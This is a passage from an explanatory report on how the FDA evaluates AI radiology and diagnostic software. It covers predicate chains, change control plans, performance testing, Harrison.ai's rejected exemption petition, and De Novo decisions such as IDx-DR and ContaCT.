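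In some of these short links, a company is probably comparing a new version of its device with its own previous version. This makes the chains look less alarming, because the maker knows exactly what it changed and has all the old test data. Links between different companies' products are harder to assess, because the second company can usually see little more than the first company's public summary and labeling.

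### One chain, from wrists to breasts

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the chains of predicates behind 98 radiology programs that help doctors detect, diagnose or prioritize findings. One chain begins with OsteoDetect, which looks for wrist fractures on X-rays. It had no predicate when the FDA granted its De Novo request in 2018. The maker had tested the software on 1,000 X-ray images and asked 24 clinicians to read 200 cases with and without it.

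The next device in the chain is Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms. Its maker named OsteoDetect as the predicate. The two devices differ in organ, disease and kind of X-ray, but they share the general purpose of helping a doctor find and assess something suspicious on an image. OsteoDetect's results on wrists couldn't show whether Transpara worked on breasts, so the maker needed new evidence. In a 2019 study in the journal *Radiology*, 14 radiologists read 240 mammography exams with and without Transpara. Their average AUC was 0.87 without it and 0.89 with it.

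Transpara then became the most popular predicate for breast programs of this kind, and the chain of clearances from it also led to a program for prostate cancer. Another branch from OsteoDetect included only fracture programs until BoneView, a fracture detector, served as the predicate for a program for pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

| Device | What it looks for | Predicate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
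| OsteoDetect | Wrist fractures | None (De Novo) | – |
| Transpara | Breast cancer | OsteoDetect | Organ, disease and type of X-ray |
| Critical Care | Pneumothorax | BoneView, a fracture detector | Organ and disease |

The classification that the FDA created for OsteoDetect covers software that helps doctors detect and characterize fractures, lesions or other disease-specific findings, so Transpara fits within it. Youssef and colleagues regard such links as mismatches because they read the classification too narrowly, as covering only fractures. Whether a link looks like a mismatch depends largely on how broadly one describes the purpose. The team recorded no mismatches among 67 triage programs that all descend from one that flags blocked arteries in the brain, although more than half were for other parts of the body.

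The legal label is still a poor guide for a hospital. In a third chain, the manufacturer claimed that EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease on heart ultrasound, was equivalent to Koios DS for Breast, which assesses breast lesions on ultrasound. A cardiologist would learn nothing useful about EchoGo Pro from that comparison and would need its own test results.

### Do evidence gaps pass down the chain?

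When a new device performs a different task from its predicate, weaknesses in the predicate's test results mostly don't carry over, contrary to the common criticism that one poorly tested predicate undermines every device that follows it. Transpara's maker could not have relied on OsteoDetect's readings of wrist X-rays, and it could not have compared the two devices directly because OsteoDetect cannot read a mammogram. Under the FDA's guidance, a maker needs more evidence the more its device differs from the predicate in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness.

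The kind of evidence required does pass from one device to the next. OsteoDetect's maker showed that clinicians read images more accurately with the software, and did not have to show that patients' wrists healed better. Transpara's maker then had to show roughly the same for mammograms. No maker in the chain had shown better patient outcomes, so equivalence could not require them. The least burdensome rule makes it difficult for a reviewer to ask a later maker for more, and any number of devices can be cleared in turn without outcome evidence, even if every maker runs a new and competent accuracy test.

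Accuracy can also fall when the task stays the same. Suppose the FDA accepted each new CT program if its sensitivity was no more than three percentage points below its predicate's. The first program finds 45 of 50 bleeds, or 90%. If each of the next four programs were three points less sensitive than the one before, the last would find 39 of the 50, or 78%, and every one would have passed its comparison. The statute sets no such margin, and nothing suggests that AI devices have declined like this. A fixed minimum sensitivity for every device of a type would prevent such a decline, as would a requirement that doctors perform better with the software than without it.

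Two programs whose clearances trace back to the same older device may therefore not perform equally well. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that measures plaque in the coronary arteries, points out that clearance does not establish that the products now on sale give comparable measurements.

The FDA can raise the standard partway down a chain. Under its guidance, reviewers can ask for different data because of new science, a pattern of adverse events or published reports of poor outcomes. This works best for failures that doctors notice and report. A program that makes no difference to patients would be unlikely to prompt a report, and without an outcome trial there might be no findings to publish.

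Outsiders often cannot judge the quality of the evidence at a given link. For 56 of the 98 programs, Youssef and colleagues found no description of how the reference standard was set, even after checking the makers' websites and the publications listed there. The FDA may have seen more in the full submissions, but a hospital cannot tell from these sources whether "bleeding" meant one radiologist's opinion or the agreement of three.

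### Changing a device after clearance

AI makers often revise their software. A maker needs a new 510(k) for any revision that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to its intended use. For other changes, the maker records its reasoning and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

Changes that do need a submission may qualify for a Special 510(k), a faster review that the FDA introduced in 1998. A company can use it for a change to its own device if well-established methods exist to check the change and reviewers can work from a summary of the results. The predicate is normally the company's previous version of the device. Almarie and colleagues counted 20 devices that used this option among the 159 AI devices cleared through 510(k)s in 2024.

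Special 510(k)s are cleared much faster than Traditional ones. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, Shrestha (2026) counted 12 Special 510(k)s among 86 AI authorizations from April to June 2026. Their median review time was 29 days, compared with 170.5 days for Traditional 510(k)s. The figures come from the consultancy Innolitics, which uses its own definition of AI and sells help with submissions, but the dates are public.

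Some of the 12 changes were more than technical. Aidoc moved a program for head scans toward a cloud-based system, Lunit updated the model and output of its mammography software, and Imeka extended its analysis of brain MRI scans to adolescents. A new patient group is among the changes that the 2014 guidance singles out, so a Special 510(k) is not always for a minor change.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker avoid even that submission. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan as part of a marketing submission, and the maker can then make those changes without a new one. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in December 2022. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* recounts that the FDA discussed how to handle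 changing AI software in a 2019 paper and issued final guidance on the plans in 2024.

The CT program's maker might propose to retrain it each year on scans from additional brands of scanner. Its plan could require every new version to find at least 90% of bleeds, and correctly identify at least 88% of scans without bleeding, in a set of 2,000 scans never used for training. The maker could release a version that reached 91% and 89%, but not one that reached 91% and 84%. Teaching the program to find skull fractures would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

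Relatively few makers have used PCCPs so far. Almarie and colleagues found them in the summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, or 17%. Shrestha's count for the second quarter of 2026 was 12 of 86, or 14%. Almarie and colleagues define AI differently from Shrestha, so the small drop means little, but the counts show no sign of rapid growth. One of the 12 was a Special 510(k) for DESKi's HeartFocus that referred to an existing plan. According to Shrestha, a maker cannot use a Special 510(k) to add a PCCP.

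With a PCCP, the FDA judges the maker's method in advance instead of reviewing each new version before release. The public decision summary still describes the version the FDA cleared, so a hospital may be running software whose latest test results aren't in any FDA document. When a competitor names the device as its predicate, the law requires the FDA to compare the new product with the version it originally reviewed. If the CT program had improved from 90% to 95% sensitivity under its plan, the competitor would still only have to match the 90%.

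## What tests does the FDA ask of an AI device seeking clearance?

Even without a trial, a maker must test its software before the FDA will clear it. For much radiology AI, the special controls for that device type specify what the maker must show, and the comparison with the predicate largely determines how good the results must be. Most of this testing measures accuracy on archived scans.

### Requirements for each type of radiology software

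The table summarizes five regulations from part 892 of title 21, as they stand in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules.

| Regulation | What the software does | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2050 | Processes, enhances or measures images | No performance test specified, only voluntary technical standards |
| 892.2060 (CADx) | Helps assess whether a lesion looks like cancer | Doctors read more accurately with it, plus standalone results |
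| 892.2070 (CADe) | Marks possible abnormalities | Doctors read more accurately with it, plus standalone results |
| 892.2080 (CADt) | Flags urgent scans for earlier reading | "Effective triage", plus standalone results |
| 892.2090 (CADe/x) | Finds abnormalities and helps diagnose them | Doctors detect or diagnose better with it, plus standalone results |

A standalone test compares the software's output with a reference standard, with no clinician involved. To show that doctors read more accurately with the software, a maker usually runs a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without it. The CADe regulation lists standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies "as applicable", which gives reviewers some discretion over which to require.

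The CADe/x regulation has the most detailed testing rules. The readers must have the same training, certification and experience as the intended users. The cases must represent typical patients, and the maker may add cases only to include enough from important groups, such as people with a second disease.

CADt software only alerts a clinician that a scan may be urgent. It may not mark the suspicious spot or remove any scan from the queue, so a radiologist still reads every one. Makers can demonstrate effective triage by showing that clinicians review flagged scans sooner, which is the regulation's example, or by using another "appropriate measure".

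None of the five regulations sets a minimum sensitivity or requires the maker to run a prospective study or measure patients' health. The four for CAD software require the device's labeling to include a detailed summary of the testing, so a hospital can ask the vendor for the labeling when the FDA's public summary omits the tests, as it often does.

Software under 892.2050 has much lighter written requirements. Its special controls are voluntary standards for storing and exchanging scans, compressing images and checking displays. Yet this category includes programs that outline organs or measure them semi-automatically, and a wrong measurement can mislead a doctor as badly as a wrong flag.

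In practice, these makers still have to prove equivalence. According to Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, when software produces measurements, the FDA mainly wants evidence that its measurements are accurate and at least as effective as manual ones. The agency also applies its guidance on CADe testing to some detection programs in this category, including those that look for colon polyps on CT scans.

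On June 17, 2026 the FDA added a regulation, 892.2055, for machine-learning software that measures images and has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Makers must test the software on data independent of the training data, report results for important groups of patients and give users a version history. A similar program without a PCCP would apparently remain under the lighter rule.

### How a standalone test works

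Suppose the maker of the program that looks for bleeding on head CT scans collects 300 archived scans from several hospitals. The maker has to keep them separate from the training scans, because a program can do well on images it was trained on without having learned to recognize bleeding.

The maker picks 150 scans with bleeding and 150 without. If only 5% of head scans show bleeding, the maker would otherwise have to collect about 3,000 scans to get 150 with bleeding, and pay experts to read them all. Adding extra diseased cases this way is called enrichment. It is reasonable, but the choice of cases can make a test too easy. A program will look better if most of the bleeds are large, or if the maker leaves out blurred scans that a hospital would have to read.

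Next, the maker needs a reference standard. Typically, three experienced radiologists read each scan without seeing the program's output, and the majority decides whether there is bleeding. If all three miss a faint bleed and the program misses it too, the test counts the program as correct. This method works less well when the diagnosis can't be confirmed from the image alone, as with a suspicious spot on a mammogram, which may need a biopsy.

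The maker then runs the program at a fixed threshold and counts the results. When a CADe/x program draws a box around the wrong bone on an X-ray that does contain a fracture, the result would count as a success if scored by the whole image, so 892.2090 requires a separate test of location.

If the program finds 135 of the 150 bleeds, its sensitivity is 90%, but another 150 bleeds would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's formula, runs from about 84% to 94%. If the maker repeated the test many times on fresh samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The interval allows only for chance in which scans ended up in the test, not for the possibility that the chosen hospitals have better scanners than others.

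Finally, the maker compares the results with goals it set beforehand. In recent triage clearances, the goal is often sensitivity and specificity above 80%. If the lower end of the interval must exceed 80%, the CT program could find as few as 130 of the 150 bleeds (87%) and still meet the sensitivity goal. The FDA encourages makers to submit their test plans for comment before testing.

Results for subgroups are much less certain. If 30 of the 150 bleeds came from one brand of scanner and the program found 27 of them, its sensitivity there would also be 90%, but the interval would run from 74% to 97%, so the maker could not rule out that the program misses a quarter of bleeds on that scanner.

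Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold for flagging a scan. Innolitics reports results at two settings for an Annalise program that flags spinal compression fractures on chest X-rays. The stricter setting lowered sensitivity from 89.3% to 85.3% and raised specificity from 89.0% to 90.9%.

### One recent clearance: eleven findings on body CT

On January 7, 2026, the FDA cleared a triage program from Aidoc that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 urgent problems, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the liver and spleen. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2026) reproduces the public record of the 510(k).

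Aidoc ran the program on 1,769 archived scans from six US sites. Three board-certified radiologists provided the reference standard. The company aimed for an AUC above 0.95, with sensitivity and specificity above 80%, for each of the 11 findings, and the program met these targets on all of them.

| Finding | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spleen injury | 99.3% (96.1–100%) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8%) |
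| Appendicitis | 98.0% (95.8–99.9%) | 98.4% (94.6–99.8%) |
| Small bowel obstruction | 95.5% (90.9–98.2%) | 96.0% (91.0–98.7%) |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 95.0% (89.9–98.0%) | 95.7% (91.0–98.4%) |
| Obstructive kidney stone | 94.0% (88.9–97.2%) | 96.9% (92.3–99.2%) |

These results are well above the 80% goals. Aidoc used about 280 scans for each finding. Eleven separate sets would have required 3,080 scans, so Aidoc must have used many of the 1,769 scans for more than one finding. The kidney stone figures are consistent with a set in which the program flagged 141 of 150 scans with stones and 4 of 130 without. If so, more than half of the scans in that set showed a stone, a far higher share than a hospital would see.

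The test scans differed from the training scans "in time or center", so some may have come from a hospital that also supplied training data. Accuracy at a new hospital could be lower.

Testing each finding separately also makes it hard to tell how many false alarms a hospital will get. The false-alarm rates for the 11 findings range from 0.7% to 4.3%. If the errors were independent, the program would wrongly flag about 23% of scans that had none of the 11 findings. The rate could be as low as about 4% if the errors all fell on the same scans. If specificity were 80% for every finding, independent errors would produce a false flag on 91% of those scans, so the 80% goal does little to limit false alarms when a program checks for many findings.

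Aidoc measured speed as the time before the program sent an alert, which averaged 45 seconds. But the regulation's example of effective triage is a shorter wait before a clinician looks at the scan. If a busy radiologist opens the alert an hour later, the time Aidoc measured is still 45 seconds.

Hospitals can't easily use these figures to choose between products. For small bowel obstruction, a competing triage program from a2z Radiology AI had a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 98.1% when tested on 675 cases from 12 sites (Innolitics, 2025). Aidoc's program had a sensitivity of 95.5%, but it may have been tested on easier cases or had a lower threshold for raising an alert. A hospital would have to run both programs on the same scans to compare them fairly.

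### Why good test results can still mean many false alarms

As the earlier example of 1,000 head scans showed, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the disease is. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here means the share of scans that show the disease. For the CT program, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, 1,000 scans would produce these results:

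| Scans with bleeding | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5%, as in the hospital | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The maker's test result can be accurate even when two out of three alerts at the hospital are wrong, which may surprise radiologists who have seen the 90% figure.

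The problem is worst in screening, where few people have the disease. Innolitics describes a program that prioritizes screening mammograms, with 89.8% sensitivity and 95.0% specificity. If five in every 1,000 women screened had cancer, the program would flag four or five of them and about 50 women without cancer, so about 8% of its alerts would be correct.

A false alarm from a triage program may do little harm if a radiologist can dismiss it in seconds, but a missed case may be more serious. The CT program would leave five of the hospital's 50 bleeds unflagged, and those scans might wait longer than before because 140 others would move ahead of them. A standalone test shows how many bleeds the program misses, but it can't show how long those patients wait.

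### How a reader study works

A standalone test can't show whether software helps a doctor. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 47 of 50 bleeds and the program finds 45. If the program's 45 are all among the radiologist's 47, it finds none that the radiologist missed. If they include all three missed bleeds, the two together could find all 50. The program's sensitivity is 90% in both cases.

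Reader studies are meant to settle this. Makers usually have several clinicians each read many cases, a design called multi-reader multi-case, or MRMC. In a common version:

1. The maker chooses cases and sets a reference standard, much as in a standalone test.
2. Each clinician reads every case twice, once with the software and once without. The two readings are weeks apart, so that the clinician is less likely to remember the case, and the order varies.
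3. For each case, the clinician records a diagnosis or rates how suspicious it looks. The ratings give an AUC for each clinician with the software and another without it.
4. Statisticians average the change across clinicians and calculate an interval around it, allowing for both the particular clinicians and the particular cases. The software passes if the whole interval is above zero.

This takes a lot of work. In the study of Transpara, the breast cancer program, 14 radiologists made 6,720 readings of 240 exams. The gain of 0.02 in their average AUC means they would correctly rank about two more of every 100 pairs of exams. The average can also rise even if some radiologists do worse with the software.

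Details of the software's design can change the result. The FDA's guidance on reader studies for CADe, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), points to the number, size and shape of the marks on the image, and whether the doctor sees them during the first reading or afterwards. The same algorithm could therefore help doctors in one product and distract them in another.

The FDA also acknowledges that clinical conditions are difficult to reproduce in a laboratory. Readers in a study know that nobody's treatment depends on their answers. They may also notice that disease is unusually common and look harder for it. In a hospital, a doctor who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may start ignoring the software, or a tired one may feel reassured when it gives no alert. A study lasting a few reading sessions is unlikely to reveal either habit.

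Even a realistic reader study would measure only diagnostic accuracy. It couldn't show whether patients did better, or whether some were treated unnecessarily for bleeds too small to matter.

The guidance lists randomized trials in actual clinical conditions among the possible designs, but cautions that they may be impractical when a disease is so rare that the maker would have to enroll an excessive number of patients. This is a reasonable concern in cancer screening. If five in 1,000 women have cancer, a study needs about 30,000 women to include 150 cancers. The concern is less convincing for head scans in an emergency department, where about 3,000 patients would include 150 with bleeds, although a trial designed to detect a reduction in deaths might still need many more.

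### Harrison.ai's petition to skip the review

On October 22, 2025, Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, asked the FDA to let experienced makers sell some new AI products without a 510(k). The petition covered CADe, CADx, CADe/x and CADt software. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), a maker with one clearance for CADe, CADx or CADe/x software could have skipped 510(k) review for new products of any of those types. To skip it for a new CADt product, the maker would have needed an earlier CADt clearance.

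The special controls would have stayed in force, so makers would still have had to run the tests described above. But the FDA would not have checked the results before the product went on sale. In exchange, makers would have had to monitor their products' performance and sell only to sites that trained their users.

The law allows the FDA to exempt a Class II device if a 510(k) is not needed to assure its safety and effectiveness. A petition for exemption counts as granted if the agency does not answer within 180 days, which put the deadline around April 20, 2026.

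Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the country, and blames regulation for this. The company wants to sell programs that check for more than 100 findings at once, and argues that the FDA's evidence requirements don't suit them. Finding 150 positive cases for each of 100 findings, some of them rare, would indeed take a great deal of work, but a program that checks for more findings can also go wrong in more ways.

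Most of the comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) argued that one product's success is little evidence that the next will work, because a program for mammograms and a program for lung nodules use different images from different patients. It also warned that the software can miss a finding without any sign of a malfunction.

The National Center for Health Research, a Washington think tank, went further in its *Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA Regulation* (2026), objecting that accuracy on archived scans does not establish a benefit to patients. If the FDA did allow exemptions, the center wanted evidence of patient-centered outcomes for tools that doctors use in clinical decisions. That requirement would have been stricter than what the FDA now requires for cleared products.

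The American College of Radiology (2026) took a middle position and proposed conditions in case the FDA granted the petition. It worried that the public would lose the 510(k) summaries, often the main source of information about a product, and that small practices couldn't check the software themselves. But it suggested that if the FDA limited the products to users qualified to interpret images unaided, reader studies might matter less and the agency could rely on standalone tests.

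Harrison.ai has since endorsed another comment's similar proposal for ordinary 510(k)s. It argues that reader studies are expensive and often unlike real practice, and that clinicians routinely verify the software's output anyway. The first two criticisms are fair, but a confident wrong answer can still mislead qualified radiologists, and dropping reader studies would remove the only common premarket test of how they respond.

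### The FDA's denial

The FDA denied the petition in a 16-page letter dated April 1, 2026. In *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (2026), Mario Aguilar of the health news outlet STAT reported that the agency rejected the proposal point by point, even though the Trump administration had told it to remove barriers for health AI companies and the new head of its digital health center had worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary. According to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the agency argued that the exemption would not serve the public and that the law did not permit it.

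*FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, by Carey, describes a dispute over whether an earlier clearance shows that a maker can be trusted to test its next product properly. The FDA's best evidence that it doesn't came from one CAD product code, a label for a narrow group of similar devices. Over several years, the FDA had put every 510(k) it cleared under that code on hold first, each time at least partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the makers already had a CAD authorization.

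Harrison.ai describes the same statistic differently, saying that it covers every 510(k) filed under the code and that performance testing was a reason in most cases. If the figure instead covers only cleared devices, it leaves out products that the FDA refused or that makers withdrew.

NIH's *Additional Information Requests* (2024) explains that the FDA puts a 510(k) on hold if it finds at least one major deficiency, which can be a missing test, an unclear method or an unsupported claim in the labeling. A hold therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the software performed badly, and Harrison.ai sees the 100% rate as a sign that the FDA's expectations need a closer look. That could be partly right, since a requirement that experienced companies never meet at the first attempt may be unclear or excessive. But the figure also undermines the petition, which depended on those companies meeting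 the same requirements with nobody checking before sale.

The petition also argued that radiologists could readily detect changes in the software's performance by looking at the images. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis often isn't known when the images are read. For example, a radiologist who sees a mark on a screening mammogram may need a biopsy to find out whether it is a false alarm.

Harrison.ai's argument is stronger for triage, because a radiologist reads every scan and will probably see a large bleed that the program missed. But radiologists who catch single errors may still not notice that the program is getting worse. If the CT program's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, a hospital with 50 bleeds a year would see ten misses instead of five, and might attribute the difference to chance even if someone was counting.

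The petition also cited the small number of adverse event reports about these products. The FDA answered that failures such as false positives don't appear as adverse events, and that its reviews may be one reason there are few reports and recalls. Neither side could prove its explanation from the reports alone.

The agency suggested that makers use PCCPs to achieve some of the petition's aims. Harrison.ai objects that these plans don't solve its main problem, the amount of evidence needed to bring a program that detects many findings to market. In November 2026 the company announced, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, that the FDA had given breakthrough status to its software for drafting radiology reports. The designation offers priority review and more contact with the agency, but the company still needs authorization to sell the software.

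## What do De Novo and premarket approval ask of AI devices?

A maker whose device has no suitable predicate has to persuade the FDA with evidence about the device itself, through either De Novo classification or premarket approval (PMA). Both routes require "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective, but neither prescribes a particular kind of study.

### What the FDA decides in a De Novo request

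A maker can request De Novo classification after the FDA has refused its 510(k), or go straight to De Novo if the maker concludes that no predicate exists. In either case, the FDA has to decide whether general and special controls are enough to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, as it explained in its order on a program that predicts breast cancer risk (FDA, 2025).

If the program that looks for bleeding on head CT scans were the first of its kind, the FDA would list the ways the program could harm patients, such as a missed bleed that delays treatment or a false alarm that pushes another patient's scan down the queue. It would match each risk with measures to reduce it, such as performance tests, user training and warnings in the labeling, and then judge whether the program's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. If they did, the FDA would grant the request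 and turn those measures into special controls, which later makers of the same type of program would also have to follow.

The FDA therefore has a lot of freedom to decide what evidence to require. It could require a randomized trial for one new type of software and accept archived scans for another. The decision summaries for four AI devices show how it has used that freedom.

| Device | Study design | Sample | Main result | Patient-centered outcomes |
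|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (2018) | Prospective | 819 patients analyzed | Sensitivity 87.4%, specificity 89.5% | None |
| ContaCT (2018) | Retrospective | 300 scans | Sensitivity 87.8%, specificity 89.6% | None |
| Sepsis ImmunoScore (2024) | Retrospective, on data collected prospectively | 698 patients in the results | Sepsis in 3% of the lowest risk category and 70% of the highest | Deaths and intensive care, as events to predict |
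| Allix5 (2025) | Retrospective | 77,511 mammography exams | AUC 0.70 for cancer within five years | Cancer diagnoses, as events to predict |

### IDx-DR: a prospective test in primary care

IDx-DR checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images, so a primary care clinic can use it without an eye specialist. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which describes the most realistic test of the four.

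The company enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of each patient's eyes with a different camera. Three expert readers graded those images by majority vote, without seeing the software's result, and their grades served as the reference standard.

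IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy (87.4% sensitivity) and gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5% specificity). Both estimates exceeded the company's goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.9%, so the study did not rule out a true sensitivity below the goal. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% in a worst-case calculation that counted 35 of the patients without a completed expert grade as having the disease.

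This study showed that inexperienced staff could usually get usable images, which a test on archived photographs couldn't have shown. The software could give a result for 96% of the patients whom the experts had graded. The FDA made this kind of evidence a special control, so later makers of retinal diagnostic software must test their products under the conditions in which clinics will use them. They must also measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera.

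The study's endpoints covered only the diagnosis, not whether patients with a positive result went to an eye doctor or kept their sight. The FDA credited the device with "potential prevention of significant vision loss," reasoning that earlier detection can lead to timely treatment.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) published the full results in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* on August 28, more than four months after the FDA granted the request. The University of Iowa (2018), where an ophthalmologist had designed the system, called the paper the first look at the data behind the authorization.

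### ContaCT: archived scans and minutes saved

Viz.ai's ContaCT looks for a blocked large artery in the brain on CT angiograms, scans taken after an injection of dye. If it finds one, it sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone, while a radiologist reads the scan as usual. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, the company tested it on 300 archived scans from two US sites, about half of them with a blockage. Neuroradiologists provided the reference standard.

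ContaCT's sensitivity and specificity were almost the same as IDx-DR's, but its study was less informative. Viz.ai left out scans with technical problems such as metal artifacts, missing slices or badly timed dye. The FDA also redacted the company's performance goals from the public summary, so hospitals can't tell how high they were.

To show that the alerts would be useful, Viz.ai timed them on the archived scans and checked the original radiology reports for when a radiologist had notified the specialist. Only 85 of the 300 reports gave a time, and 44 of those were for blockages that ContaCT had also found. For these 44 patients, the average time from scan to notification was 7.3 minutes with ContaCT and 58.7 minutes in ordinary care. ContaCT's alert would have come first in 42 cases.

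This comparison leaves out the blockages that ContaCT missed, for which it would have saved no time. The FDA acknowledged that using a subset of cases might have introduced some bias, but considered the 51-minute difference large enough to outweigh it. The FDA is probably right about when the alert goes out, but the study didn't test how soon a specialist would have looked at it.

The FDA used published research to connect the minutes saved with patients' health. One paper it cited estimated that each minute saved before treatment gives a stroke patient an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life. If treatment started the full 51 minutes sooner, the gain would be about 216 days, or seven months. But a specialist who is alerted earlier may still have to wait for an ambulance transfer or an operating room. The agency noted that getting the patient to treatment after the alert depended on the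 regional health system. The company ran ContaCT on scans from care the 300 patients had already received, so the software could not have sped up their treatment.

The FDA accepted this evidence partly because it saw little risk. If ContaCT misses a blockage, ordinary care continues, and a specialist can dismiss a false alarm after a brief look. This argument depends on radiologists working just as quickly when no alert appears, and a test on archived scans cannot show whether they do. The clearances of dozens of later triage programs trace back to ContaCT, so the decision influenced the evidence for those products too.

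### Sepsis ImmunoScore: deaths as something to predict

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore uses up to 22 items from a patient's record, including vital signs and blood tests, to calculate a risk score and place the patient in one of four risk categories. Doctors can order it for adults they already suspect of having sepsis.

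Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces a decision summary that describes the main test as a retrospective study with prospectively collected data. Three hospitals had recruited patients in sequence and stored their blood samples. Prenosis later ran the software on the records and samples, so the score could not affect anyone's care. A review that counts devices with prospectively collected data could include this one, although the device's study was much less like real use than IDx-DR's.

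According to the summary's tables, two of the three hospitals had supplied 180 patients for tuning, the stage at which the company checked the software's performance and decided whether it needed more training. Yet the summary describes all three as independent of the sites used to develop the software. Only Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with about half the patients in the results, had not been used in development.

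Three physicians reviewed each patient's chart to decide whether the patient had sepsis. The software's AUC was 0.81, against a goal of 0.75. The company also met the main endpoint, which required the share of patients with sepsis to rise from each risk category to the next, with clear gaps between categories two steps apart. The summary lists 746 patients in the study, but the results by category cover 698.

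| Risk category | Patients | Sepsis within 24 hours | Intensive care within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 11 (4.7%) | 0 |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 20 (12.7%) | 3 (1.9%) |
| High | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 71 (25.7%) | 24 (8.7%) |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 18 (54.5%) | 6 (18.2%) |

The software clearly separated patients who were likely to die from those who were not, and death is an outcome that plainly matters to patients. But because the score did not affect anyone's care, the study could not show whether using it prevents deaths. A score can predict death very well without preventing any, for instance if doctors already know which patients are sickest.

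The timing of the results makes this a real possibility. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 had developed it before the software's result was available. The score could still have helped any whose doctors had not yet recognized it, but it could have given advance warning for only the other 52.

The FDA was also concerned about the seven patients with sepsis whom the software rated low-risk, because that rating might delay treatment. None of the seven died and one went to intensive care. The agency took this as a sign that the cases the software missed tended to be milder, though seven patients are too few to establish that.

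*FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, describes better patient outcomes only as a possibility. The University of Illinois Research Park's *EnterpriseWorks Graduate Prenosis Receives FDA Clearance on Sepsis ImmunoScore* reported that Prenosis planned further studies of the tool's accuracy and its effect on clinical decisions.

### Allix5: predicting cancer five years ahead

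The program in the FDA's 2025 order uses an ordinary screening mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within five years. The agency's documents call it Allix5, and Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears first AI tool for breast cancer risk prediction from startup* gives its market name as Clairity Breast.

Clairity, the maker, used by far the largest test set of the four. According to Innolitics' *Allix5*, Clairity ran the software on 77,511 archived exams from 44,112 patients at five sites that had supplied no training data. Doctors had diagnosed breast cancer within five years of 1,723 exams. The software's AUC was 0.70, above the goal of 0.64, which was based on the published performance of older risk models, which use information such as age and family history.

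Part of that result came from cancers that were already present at the time of the exam. In 439 exams, about a quarter of the cancer cases, a radiologist had seen something suspicious and a biopsy confirmed cancer within 90 days. Without these exams, the AUC fell to 0.66, still above the goal. The FDA considered the remaining women the more important group, because a risk score is more likely to change their care.

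In that group, the AUC was 0.68 for White women and 0.63 for Black women, just below the goal. The FDA still counted Allix5's performance in Black women among its benefits, since older models tend to be less accurate for them. It based this on results that included the existing cancers, where the AUC for Black women was 0.67. By the FDA's own reasoning, the 0.63 is more relevant to most women who get a score.

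The company also had to show good calibration, meaning that predicted risks match actual cancer rates. If the software gives 1,000 women a risk of 3% each, about 30 of them should develop cancer. Among women without an existing cancer, the highest-scoring tenth of exams had an average predicted risk of 8.7% but an observed rate of 5.7%. The FDA judged that this might not affect care much, since guidelines already recommend extra screening or prevention at a risk of about 1.7% or 3%. It required a warning about scores above 5%.

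Clairity's study tracked breast cancer diagnoses instead of relying on experts' readings of images. But the women received their usual care without the score, so the study can't show whether a high score would lead to extra scans that find cancers early enough to save lives, or mainly to unnecessary tests and worry.

Unlike the special controls for the 2018 devices, those for Allix5 require the maker, Clairity, to monitor the software's performance after sale and tell users how well it is currently working. Makers of later programs of this type must do the same. Clairity could meet this requirement by continuing to check discrimination and calibration, without finding out whether women benefit.

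### What premarket approval adds

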